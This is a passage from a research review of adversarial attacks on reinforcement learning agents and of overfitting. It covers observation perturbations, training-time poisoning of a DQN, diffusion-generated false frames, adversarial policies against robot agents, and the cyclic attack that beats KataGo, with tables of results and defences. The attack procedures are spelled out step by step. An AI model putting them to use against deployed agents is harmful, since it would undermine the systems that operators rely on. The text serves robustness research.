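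This transfer is evidence against overfitting to a single training run. Each policy started from its own random weights and gathered its own training data, so a quirk of one run would be unlikely to affect the others. But the researchers trained and tested all the policies for a game on that same game, so the policies could share a dependence on something peculiar to its screens.

### Attacking a policy while it learns

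Behzadan and Munir attacked a DQN during training. Each DQN update depends on the next state s′. If an attacker alters s′ before the learner receives it, the learner chooses its next action from the altered image and also stores that image for use in later updates.

The attacker in their design knows the format of the input, the reward function and roughly how often the learner refreshes the copy of its network that computes the targets for its updates. It does not know the learner's weights or exact architecture. It can change pixels by a limited amount, but not the score. The attack has two preparatory steps and a cycle that repeats during play:

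1. The attacker trains a separate DQN on the opposite of the learner's reward, which produces a policy for losing at Pong.
2. The attacker creates a replica of the learner's network with random starting weights.
3. At each step of play, the attacker observes the state, action, reward and next state s′, and looks up which action the losing policy would take in s′.
4. The attacker crafts a small change to s′ that makes the replica prefer this action.
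5. The attacker trains the replica on this experience and passes the altered s′ to the learner.

The replica thus learns alongside its target.

Behzadan and Munir first tested whether targeted perturbations could make a DQN choose a randomly selected action other than the best one. They took copies of the network at intervals during training and tested them on 100 observations drawn at random from its replay memory. They used FGSM and the Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA), which calculates how strongly each pixel influences each output and alters the most useful pixels first. JSMA succeeded on all 100 observations throughout training. With a fixed limit on the perturbation, FGSM's success rate fell by about one percentage point per 100,000 training observations.

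They then trained a second network of similar design on the same replay memory. More than 70% of the perturbations from each method also worked against it. In the full attack, the learner's reward soon fell below that of an undisturbed DQN, and the learner kept losing for the rest of the experiment.

These results come from one simple game. Even undisturbed, the DQN had only a 51% win rate against a basic computer opponent after about 16 hours of training. The 70% transfer figure may also be too high for a network that has gathered its own experience, because both networks here learned from the same stored experience. In Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiments, shared training images greatly increased transfer at the larger distortion. Huang and colleagues' policies gathered their own experience, so their transfer results are better evidence for that case.

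The final experiment also does not show what the learner had learned, because the perturbations continued throughout. The losses could come from damaged weights, from altered screens during play, or from both. Stopping the attack and testing the learner on unaltered screens would separate these causes. Neither cause is overfitting in the classical sense, because the attacker had corrupted the data the policy was learning from.

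### Random noise and the choice of moment

In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) tested whether random noise disrupts a Pong policy trained with A3C as much as FGSM changes of the same size. They added a random amount between zero and a maximum β to each pixel. Noise with β up to 0.02 had little effect, but β of 0.05 or more severely reduced the score. FGSM succeeded with much smaller changes, including ε = 0.001. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, as it does for classifiers.

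The policy failed at β = 0.05 even though nobody had chosen that noise to do harm. Atari games draw clean screens, so training did not require the policy to ignore noise. Its sensitivity could therefore come from relying on conditions that held only during training.

Kos and Song also varied how often they perturbed frames. Perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 per episode, was not very effective. They then perturbed a frame only when the policy's value function, which estimates future reward, exceeded 1.4. This took about 120 perturbations per episode and did far more damage, presumably because a high estimate means the agent is close to scoring.

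In another test, they computed a new perturbation only every tenth frame and reused it in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame, so a perturbation can work on frames it wasn't computed for. That fits Goodfellow and colleagues' view that adversarial examples lie along broad directions better than Szegedy and colleagues' view that they lie in tiny pockets. However, neighbouring frames of Pong differ very little, so this is not a severe test.

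Kos and Song mapped the policy's choice of action around a single frame. They moved the input along the FGSM direction and along a random direction perpendicular to it, and recorded the action at each point. The map was fragmented, even after they merged action codes that have the same effect in the game. Some of the fragmentation may be due to chance, because an A3C policy draws its actions at random and each point shows the most common action in only seven draws.

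Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, treated timing as an optimisation problem. Let bₜ be 1 if the attacker perturbs step t and 0 if not, let δₜ be the perturbation, and let R be the agent's expected return over an episode of L steps. The attacker's problem is to

minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L) subject to b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ,

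where Γ is the number of perturbations allowed. There are 2^L possible schedules, or about 10³⁰ for only 100 steps, and each perturbation changes the states that follow. Lin and colleagues therefore used a rule of thumb based on how strongly the policy prefers its best action to its worst:

c(s) = max π(s, a) − min π(s, a).

For a DQN, the attacker first converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax. The attacker perturbs the frame only if c(s), which measures how strongly the policy prefers some actions over others, reaches a chosen threshold, and then searches for a small change that makes the policy take its least preferred action. In Pong, the preference is weak when the ball is far away, because the paddle can move either way without harm, and strong just before the ball arrives, when a wrong move loses the point.

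Across five Atari games, this attack perturbed only about a quarter of the steps but reduced the reward as much as attacking every step. Most of the perturbations in an attack on every step are therefore unnecessary. The score is also a poor measure of how often a policy errs, because many errors don't lower it and a few lower it a great deal.

Lin and colleagues' second tactic, the enchanting attack, tries to lead the agent to a chosen state. A video-prediction network predicts the screen that a sequence of actions would produce. The attacker samples 2,000 sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target, samples new sequences from a distribution fitted to those 400, and repeats. The attacker then perturbs the agent's input to induce the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. The agent reached the target state more than 70%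 of the time.

### Attackers that learn

A rule such as Lin and colleagues' may miss the most damaging sequence of perturbations. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning to search for it. If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the agent as part of the environment. The attacker observes the true state s, shows the agent a nearby state ŝ, and receives −r whenever the agent receives r. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so under mild conditions an optimal attacker exists and a standard algorithm can approximate it. The attacker learns by trial and error, so it does not need the agent's gradients.

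Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained attackers with PPO against four simulated robots, which receive between 11 and 111 numbers about their state instead of images. The table gives average rewards over 50 episodes, with maximum-norm perturbation limits between 0.05 and 0.15.

| Robot and number of inputs | No attack | Random noise | Strongest earlier attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
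| Hopper, 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d, 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah, 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 489 | −660 |
| Ant, 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 268 | −872 |

The earlier attacks could bring Ant and HalfCheetah almost to a stop. The learned attacker made them move in the wrong direction, which gives a negative reward. High input dimension cannot fully explain why these attacks work. Hopper has only 11 inputs, so small changes cannot add up as they do over the 28,224 values of an Atari input. Its losses must have other causes as well, such as the larger changes allowed to each input and the consequences of each wrong movement.

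For images, an attacker of this type has to learn a perturbation with thousands of values. PA-AD, the method in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), divides this task in two. A "director" uses reinforcement learning to decide in which direction to push the policy's output, so it can learn which errors reduce the policy's reward later in the game. An "actor" then computes a change to the input that moves the output in that direction. This second step needs no reinforcement learning and is similar to the problem that FGSM solves for a classifier.

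### Frames that show a different situation

By 2025, several defences could withstand attacks of this kind. Some use a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, to reconstruct the true frame before the policy acts. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that these defences succeed because norm-limited noise seldom changes what a picture shows. In their driving example, the pedestrians remain in place even when each pixel can change by up to 15/255.

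Their own attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to generate a false frame. The model has learned to produce a plausible next frame from the preceding ones. At each stage of generation, the attacker also adjusts the image to lower

Q(s, π(s̃)),

where s is the true state and s̃ is the false frame. This is the value, in the real situation, of the action that the policy takes in response to the false one. A second network, which has learned to reconstruct genuine frames, steers the result away from unrealistic images. The attacker needs a great deal of access, including the agent's policy, its defences and the true state at every step.

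One version of the attack, SHIFT-O, generates each frame from the true history. In the driving simulator, it removes pedestrians from a crossing and leaves the rest of the scene mostly unchanged. The other version, SHIFT-I, continues from the false frames the agent has already received, and can build a consistent but imaginary sequence in which the car has already passed the crossing.

SHIFT-O and SHIFT-I both reduced an undefended DQN's Pong score from 21 to −21, the worst possible result. In the driving simulator, the score fell from 40.3 to 9.8 with SHIFT-O and to 6.2 with SHIFT-I. The highest-scoring defended Pong agent averaged only −14 under continuous attack.

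Sun and colleagues also tested attacks on only a quarter of the steps. SHIFT-O then often did much less harm. In the shooting game Doom, for example, an undefended DQN scored 55.0, compared with 75.4 without an attack and −354 under continuous attack. SHIFT-I remained highly damaging in most cases, but the comparison is uneven. Between attacks, SHIFT-I stops steering frames towards bad actions but still replaces them to keep its imaginary sequence consistent.

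### Wrong actions and accumulating errors

An attack on observations lowers a score in two stages. First, an altered frame causes an error of perception that leads to a wrong action at that step. The action then changes what happens next, so the same error rate can lower the score by very different amounts. Suppose an attack changes the action on 10% of steps. If each wrong action loses only that step's reward, the score falls by about 10%. If any wrong action ends the run, the chance of surviving 50 steps is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

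A researcher can separate the two stages by comparing the policy's action on the altered frame with its action on the true frame at the same step. Sun and colleagues report how often the two actions differ. The figures below are for an agent with a diffusion-based defence playing Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. An undefended DQN scores 34.1 in this game without an attack.

| Attack | Actions changed | Score |
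|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack, budget 15/255 | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| PA-AD, budget 15/255 | 10.3% | 29.0 |
| Rotation of the image by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

PA-AD changed three times as many actions as the iterative attack, but the agent's score was the same under both. The rotation changed slightly more actions than SHIFT-O but lowered the agent's score less, which makes sense because SHIFT selects frames that lead to low-value actions. A reader who looked only at the score would think the rotation disturbs the policy less than SHIFT-O.

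Errors can also accumulate inside an agent that has a memory. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop. These agents condense each frame into an internal state, carry it from step to step and choose actions from it. The benchmark has 20 tasks, ten with a robot arm and ten with other simulated bodies, such as a walker or a pole on a cart. The attacker has full access to the network.

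Small perturbations still work well against these agents. The researchers averaged performance over a range of perturbation sizes, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents overall, scored 0.82 under random noise on the ten non-arm tasks. Five gradient-based attacks reduced this to between 0.35 and 0.42. The attacks targeted different parts of the agent, and the one that made the agent underestimate its future reward was the most damaging in 32 of 80 combinations of agent and task. Dreamer agents estimate reward and choose actions with separate parts of the network, so this attack probably works by corrupting the internal state that both parts share.

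For small perturbations, Zhang, Tan and colleagues approximate the effect on the action at time t by a sum over all the frames so far. In simplified notation, the change in the action is roughly

Σ H · Aₜ · Aₜ₋₁ · … · Aₖ₊₁ · Bₖ · δₖ, summed over k ≤ t.

Here δₖ is the perturbation of frame k, Bₖ describes how it changes the internal state, each A describes how much of that change remains after one update, and H describes how the state affects the action. If every update halves the change, 1/32 of it is left after five steps. If the updates preserve or magnify it, earlier perturbations keep affecting later actions.

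The researchers studied accumulation by attacking only some of the frames in four tasks. The table shows R2-Dreamer's performance under random noise and its average performance under the five gradient-based attacks, calculated from the results for each attack.

| Frames attacked | Random noise | Gradient-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| First half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.71 |
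| Second half of the episode | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Every second frame | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Attacking the first half did more harm than attacking the second half, although both attacks involved the same number of frames. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that early perturbations contaminate the agent's memory. That is plausible, but the early attack could also leave the robot in a bad position, from which even an agent with an accurate memory would need time to recover. The formula does not cover this possibility because it leaves out the effect of wrong actions on the environment.

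Accumulation was limited. Performance after a first-half attack was much closer to the second-half result than to the continuous-attack result, so the agent must have recovered a good deal once the frames were clean. Perturbing every fourth frame did little more harm than random noise, which is consistent with the weak effect Kos and Song found when perturbing every tenth frame. Lin and colleagues did full damage by perturbing only a quarter of the frames, but they picked the critical ones.

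### Why a lower score does not prove overfitting

Zhang, Chen and colleagues distinguish the fragility of the neural network from weaknesses of the policy itself. To show that a policy can have weaknesses even without a neural network, they use a small grid with a target worth +1 and traps worth −1. The agent's policy is a table with one move for each cell, computed exactly from the rules of the grid, so there is no training sample to overfit. Without interference, the agent always reaches the target.

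The attacker may report that the agent is in a neighbouring cell. Such false reports make the agent walk into a trap repeatedly, because a move that is safe in the reported cell can be disastrous in the real one. The original policy was perfectly fitted to a task without false reports. The researchers then computed a policy that also uses past observations, and it almost eliminated the effect of the attack.

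Zhang and colleagues still think the network is probably the main source of weakness in Atari games. Their grid shows only that a lower score is not enough to establish this. A lower score is also not enough when an attack changes the content of the picture. If SHIFT removes the pedestrians from a frame, a policy that brakes correctly for every visible pedestrian will drive on, as would a human driver with the same view. Huang and colleagues' fake ball is a less clear case because the real ball remains visible, but a person might also hesitate between the two. A perturbation of 0.001 per value leaves no such doubt, so it is better evidence that something is wrong with what the network has learned.

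Environment overfitting may account for part of the loss. A few wrong actions can take an agent into positions that it rarely or never saw in training, where it may play badly even on clean frames. A direct test would place an undisturbed agent in those positions and see whether it recovers. Attacking only the first half of an episode approximates this test. R2-Dreamer partly recovered after such an attack, which suggests that unfamiliar positions were not its main problem.

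Testing for the classical kind of overfitting would require comparing the attack's success on training frames with its success on new frames. The experiments on Atari games and simulated robots do not make this comparison, because they tested each agent in the game or task it had learned. Behzadan and Munir took 100 observations from the learner's own replay memory, and JSMA succeeded on all of them. As with Szegedy and colleagues' training digits, this counts against overfitting to the stored data as the cause. The slow decline in FGSM's success during training is only weak evidence for the same conclusion, because a DQN collects new experience as it trains, so the later networks had also learned from more varied data.

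## Attacks by an opponent in the same game

An opponent in a two-player game can only make its own side's legal moves, so the victim observes real game events rather than images altered by an attacker. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies*, 2019) studied opponents trained to make one particular agent fail using only such moves, and called these opponents adversarial policies.

An adversary reveals a specific weakness in the victim when it beats the victim but loses to ordinary players that the victim beats. The victim's loss alone does not prove such a weakness, because the adversary could simply be a stronger player.

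### Simulated runners, goalkeepers and wrestlers

Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated-robot policies that Bansal and colleagues had released in 2018. Each policy receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. Bansal and colleagues had trained the policies by self-play, in which each agent played randomly chosen old versions of its opponent for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. This training should have prepared each agent for a range of opponents.

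To train an adversary, Gleave and colleagues froze the victim's weights, which makes the victim part of the environment, as in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' learned attack. If T(s, a, b) gives the next state when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b, the adversary faces the one-player problem

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from the victim's policy in state s.

The researchers trained the adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training, and rewarded it only at the end of each game. The adversary could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

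In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop the runner. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shoot-out, the adversarial goalkeeper also never stood up, yet it beat the median kicker more often than any ordinary goalkeeper did.

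In the sumo game, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

The adversarial blocker won because of what the runner observed about it, rather than by getting in the runner's way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by replacing the runner's information about its opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker, so it could still run well. The information normally helped the runner, since the ordinary blocker's win rate rose from 47% to 78% when it was replaced.

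Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the failure. Opponents that moved randomly or not at all were also unlike anything in training, but they won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shoot-outs, where a kicker can lose simply by missing.

Gleave and colleagues also compared the activity inside the victims' networks against different opponents. They recorded the outputs of 128 units over 20,000 time steps against a normal opponent and fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a combination of 20 bell-shaped clusters. They then used the model to estimate how probable the activity was against other opponents. Activity was least probable against adversaries and only slightly more probable against random opponents. Random opponents seldom won in two of the games, so unusual activity alone is not enough to cause the failures.

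The researchers expected a victim to be easier to attack when the adversary controls more of its inputs. In sumo between humanoids, 24 of the victim's inputs describe the opponent's joints. The adversary won much less often in sumo between four-legged "ants", where only 15 inputs do. This fits the hypothesis, but it compares only two bodies, and a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass to around 10%. If the runner trained only against the adversary, it forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both mostly avoided this, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose to 57%. Repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced new adversaries that won at least as often as the first. These lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the training may have removed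 the original confusion but left the runner vulnerable to tripping.

### A poor Go player that beats KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, which might explain their weaknesses. Go is a better test because the strongest programs play far better than people. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to control more of the board than their opponent. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it.

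Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. Its network, trained by self-play, gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo also searches before it moves, by building a tree of possible continuations. On its own turns in the tree, it follows the move c with the highest value of

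V(c) + α · π(c) · √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c)).

Here V(c) is the average estimate for the positions already examined after c, and π(c) is the network's probability for c. N is the number of positions in the tree from the current one onwards, n(c) is the number after c, and α sets how much the search favours moves it has explored less. Each "visit" extends the search by one step. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is superhuman with 128 visits per move.

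The adversary searches in a similar way, usually with 600 visits, but on the victim's turns it draws the move from KataGo's network instead of its own. This requires running KataGo's network on chosen positions, but not seeing its weights. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves, first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger versions with more search.

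The first adversary exploited the rule that two consecutive passes end the game. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won on points. Human players would normally agree to remove the stray stones before counting, but KataGo had trained under the computer rules used in these games. The adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games. After its last move, KataGo predicted, on average, that it would win by 134.5 points, but it lost by about 86 once the adversary passed. When Wang and colleagues barred KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost every game.

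They then trained a second adversary against the patched program, and it found the cyclic attack:

1. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed.
2. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up in a ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It captures the whole ring before KataGo defends it.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, even a player with a few months' experience might have found a move that saved the ring.

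This adversary won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits, and 72% of 50 when KataGo used ten million, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Yet the adversary ranked at about novice level on a public Go server.

More search helped in some positions. The expert chose ten where KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the fully trained adversary set traps that took deeper search to detect. In five positions from the adversary's wins against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move every time with a billion visits.

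### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still choosing its moves by predicting what KataGo would do.

People can also use the attack. The Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot then available on the server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players have since used the method against FineArt, Sai and other programs. The attack is therefore a general strategy that doesn't depend on a special sequence of moves.

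Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by comparing pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. One position in each pair had a complete ring and the other a broken one, but both had the same best move and winner. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was clearest in two or three channels (internal maps of the board) in layer 26 of the network. Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels, which links them to the error, although the error may originate in an earlier layer.

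### Defences that stop one attack at a time

In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's developer, changed KataGo's self-play training so that about 0.08% of games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

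Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In iterated adversarial training, the victim and the adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large groups.

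The table gives results against new or further-trained adversaries, all using 600 visits per move. The last column compares the adversary's total training compute with the victim's.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
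| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then cannot capture in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Its network had trained under this rule and receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

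Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic adversary's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which built a larger ring and won 75% of games.

In the nine-round experiment, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Each victim, using 256 visits, quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it trained on. Each new adversary again used a ring, but varied its size, its position or the stones inside it. People find the variants about equally easy to stop. The defence also seems to have made the victim weaker overall, since the original KataGo beat the final victim in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

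*Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that finding new attacks took more compute than attacking an undefended KataGo. The difference depends on how much the victim searches. A new adversary reached a win rate above 60% against the final victim at 256 visits sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit KataGo, but it won 4% of games when the victim used 4,096 visits.

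The vision transformer was a test of Wu's explanation. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates this program just below superhuman strength at 32,768 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against the program, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, it won the 78% shown in the table, so the weakness does not require convolution. The compute figure is high because the program's training was short. The adversary's extra training alone took less compute than training the program did.

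Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, but finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which might reduce this compute because it searches for situations that expose a fixed policy's errors without training an opponent. Even if finding such situations took little compute, they would help only if the victim learned something from them that carried over to new variants.

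### Too few opponents or a faulty rule

These failures could be a form of environment overfitting, with opponents taking the place of game levels. If so, the victims learned to handle their self-play opponents and would improve if they trained against more opponents. Their weaknesses should also differ between training runs. The adversaries' success did vary widely across the three sumo victims, which came from separate runs. The passing trick was also partly specific to one version of KataGo. As the adversary specialised against the final version, its win rate against a version from about a quarter of the way through training fell to around 22%.

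The cyclic attack better fits the alternative explanation, that the victim learned a faulty general rule that ordinary opponents never expose. An adversary that beat the final KataGo playing without search also did well against the version a quarter of the way through training, so the rest of KataGo's self-play had not removed the fault. Separately trained programs have the same weakness, including one with a different type of network. The comparison of complete and broken rings also points to a specific misjudgement rather than general confusion in unfamiliar positions.

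Shared training methods complicate this conclusion. These programs all appear to have learned through similar self-play, and large rings are very rare in normal games, so all of them could have trained on too few examples of rings. But KataGo plays superbly against ordinary opponents that were not part of its training, so it shows no sign of overfitting in the classical sense. Its fault is closer to that of the CoinRun policy that simply heads right, because a rule that misjudges rings seldom leads to a loss in normal games.

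Training on rings taught KataGo to handle the variants it trained on but left it vulnerable to others, which suggests that missing experience was not the whole problem. After nine rounds, the victim lost only a few per cent of games at moderate search to adversaries it had trained against, but 81% to a new one. That could be overfitting to the adversaries. However, the comparison does not fairly measure a generalisation gap, because the new adversary had trained specifically against this victim. A fairer test would use adversaries trained against other victims and kept out of this one's training.

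Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because an agent that always meets an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way may have little reason to explore unusual strategies. They reached this view mainly by ruling out convolution as the cause, and they do not exclude a broader limitation of deep learning. They propose trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly for play that no opponent can exploit. If a more varied population removed the weakness without anyone supplying ring positions, that would favour the first reading, because the victims would have lacked only the right opponents.

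## Small changes to a game that no attacker chose

An attacker searches for the change that does the most damage, so a successful attack shows how bad the worst case is, but not how the policy copes with ordinary changes. The attack studies therefore need a control condition with small changes that nobody chose for their harm. If a policy fails under those changes too, a worst-case search isn't needed to explain its brittleness, and poor generalisation becomes a more likely cause. Kos and Song used random noise as one such control, but it altered only the pixels, not the game itself.

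In the studies below, the game itself changes. The changes look small to a player but are not small in the norms that limit an attack. Recolouring one line on the screen affects few pixels, but it changes each one by much more than the 0.001 that was enough for Huang and colleagues' attack. These changes are therefore not an exactly matched control for the attacks.

### Amidar with one thing changed

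In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) closely studied a single game, Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and scores the first time it covers each one. Five enemies patrol the grid on a fixed timetable, and the episode ends when one touches the player. Every game begins from the same position.

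The researchers sorted the states of a game by whether the trained agent could have met them:

- An on-policy state is one that the agent has more than a tiny chance of meeting when it follows its own policy from a normal start.
- An off-policy state is one that the agent does not meet in this way, but that some other policy could reach.
- An unreachable state is a valid position that no policy could reach from a normal start.

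A state is valid if the rules of the game determine what happens next, which excludes arbitrary pixel patterns. An Amidar board that opens with one segment already filled is valid but unreachable, because segments fill only when the player moves. Testing an agent in the game it trained on covers only on-policy states. Even without seeing any training records, a tester can be certain that the agent never trained on unreachable states.

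To produce these states, Witty and colleagues wrote their own version of Amidar, in which they could set the contents of the board. They made one of five changes before play began:

- They added one vertical line segment at a random place.
- They filled between one and four segments.
- They shifted one enemy between 1 and 20 steps along its path.
- They removed between one and four enemies.
- They moved the player's start to a random free place that was not right beside an enemy.

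The changes were small and their details were drawn at random, so they were not selected to exploit the agent's weak points. The agent was a DQN with several later refinements, trained for about 50 million actions, by which time its reward had levelled off.

Filling segments and moving the starting position hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still and often covered no segments before the episode ended. In one example, filling a single segment cut the reward to about a tenth, even though it left less of the board to cover.

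The researchers also created off-policy states by having a person, another trained agent or 10 or 20 random actions bring the game to a new position before the agent took over. The agent did better from these states than after the unreachable changes, when its episodes were consistently shorter and its estimates of future reward were less accurate.

### What the network made of the changed boards

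A DQN estimates future reward, so a tester can compare the estimate with what the agent goes on to earn. Witty and colleagues defined the value estimate error of a state s as

v̂(s) − v_π(s),

where v̂(s) is the network's estimate and v_π(s) is the return that its policy actually brings from s. In the unchanged game, the errors were small and spread about evenly around zero. In off-policy and unreachable states the network always overestimated, and the more it overestimated, the less reward the agent collected. KataGo made a similar error when it put its chance of winning above 99% shortly before losing a ring of stones.

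They also compared the activity in the network's last layer on the changed boards with its activity on training states. The boards on which the agent played worst produced activity furthest from anything in training. A slight change to the game had produced a large change in the network's internal description of it, so the network was not confusing a changed board with a familiar one and making the familiar move. Distance alone may not cause the failure, however. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, opponents that moved at random also produced unusual activity in the victims, but these opponents almost never won in two of the games.

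A low score could also mean that the changed game is harder. To check this, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each changed game and compared its score with the original agent's score in the original game.

| Change | Score of an agent trained on the changed game |
|---|---|
| Segment added | 94% |
| Segments filled | 77% |
| Enemy shifted | 74% |
| Enemies removed | 14% |
| Player's start moved | 90% |

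An agent trained on the changed games can thus still earn most of the original reward in four of them, so difficulty cannot explain a collapse in those four. The 14% with enemies removed probably means that training went badly, since fewer enemies should not make the game harder. That figure does not show what a competent agent would score.

### More varied practice

The Amidar agent began every episode in the same place, with the enemies on the same schedule, so its experience was narrow. The researchers trained another agent that took 50 random actions at the start of each training episode. It outscored the original in every condition. After human starts and after all five changes to the board, its reward was almost double the original's. With a shifted enemy, it scored close to the agent that had trained on that change.

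Two other results are also consistent with environment overfitting, though they are weaker evidence for it. Copies of the agent saved earlier in training did slightly better on the changed boards, even though they scored lower in the original game. Halving the size of the network's fully connected layers also helped somewhat.

But the random openings may not have taught the network a better description of the game. In another experiment, the researchers froze the convolutional layers, which process the image, and retrained the rest of the network on a version of the game where the enemies moved by different rules. Agents trained with random openings had no consistent advantage. They may have coped with the changed boards mainly because they had practised in more positions.

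### How many levels are enough

The Amidar agent effectively had one training level. When a program generates the levels, researchers can vary how many an agent trains on and hold some out for testing. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues did this in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), using grid mazes in which an agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, for a maximum reward of 2.1. They trained agents with A3C on 10 to 10,000 mazes and tested them on different mazes.

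In a second version of the game, a coin toss for each object in each training maze decided whether its reward was positive or negative, and the result stayed fixed for that maze. No general rule can predict these rewards, so an agent can do well only by memorising the mazes. The table gives average rewards for the three best agents with convolutional networks in the simplest mazes.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new mazes |
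|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, the agents trained on 10 mazes and on 10,000 both had perfect training scores, so nobody could have distinguished them by those scores. In the third row, a network that could memorise the coin tosses of 1,000 mazes learned a rule that worked in new mazes when such a rule existed, so a network that can memorise will not necessarily do so.

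In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues compared a standard three-layer convolutional network with a deeper one from IMPALA, a method for training agents on many machines at once. The figures are the percentages of training levels and new levels that each network solved.

| Training levels | Standard network, training | Standard network, new | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
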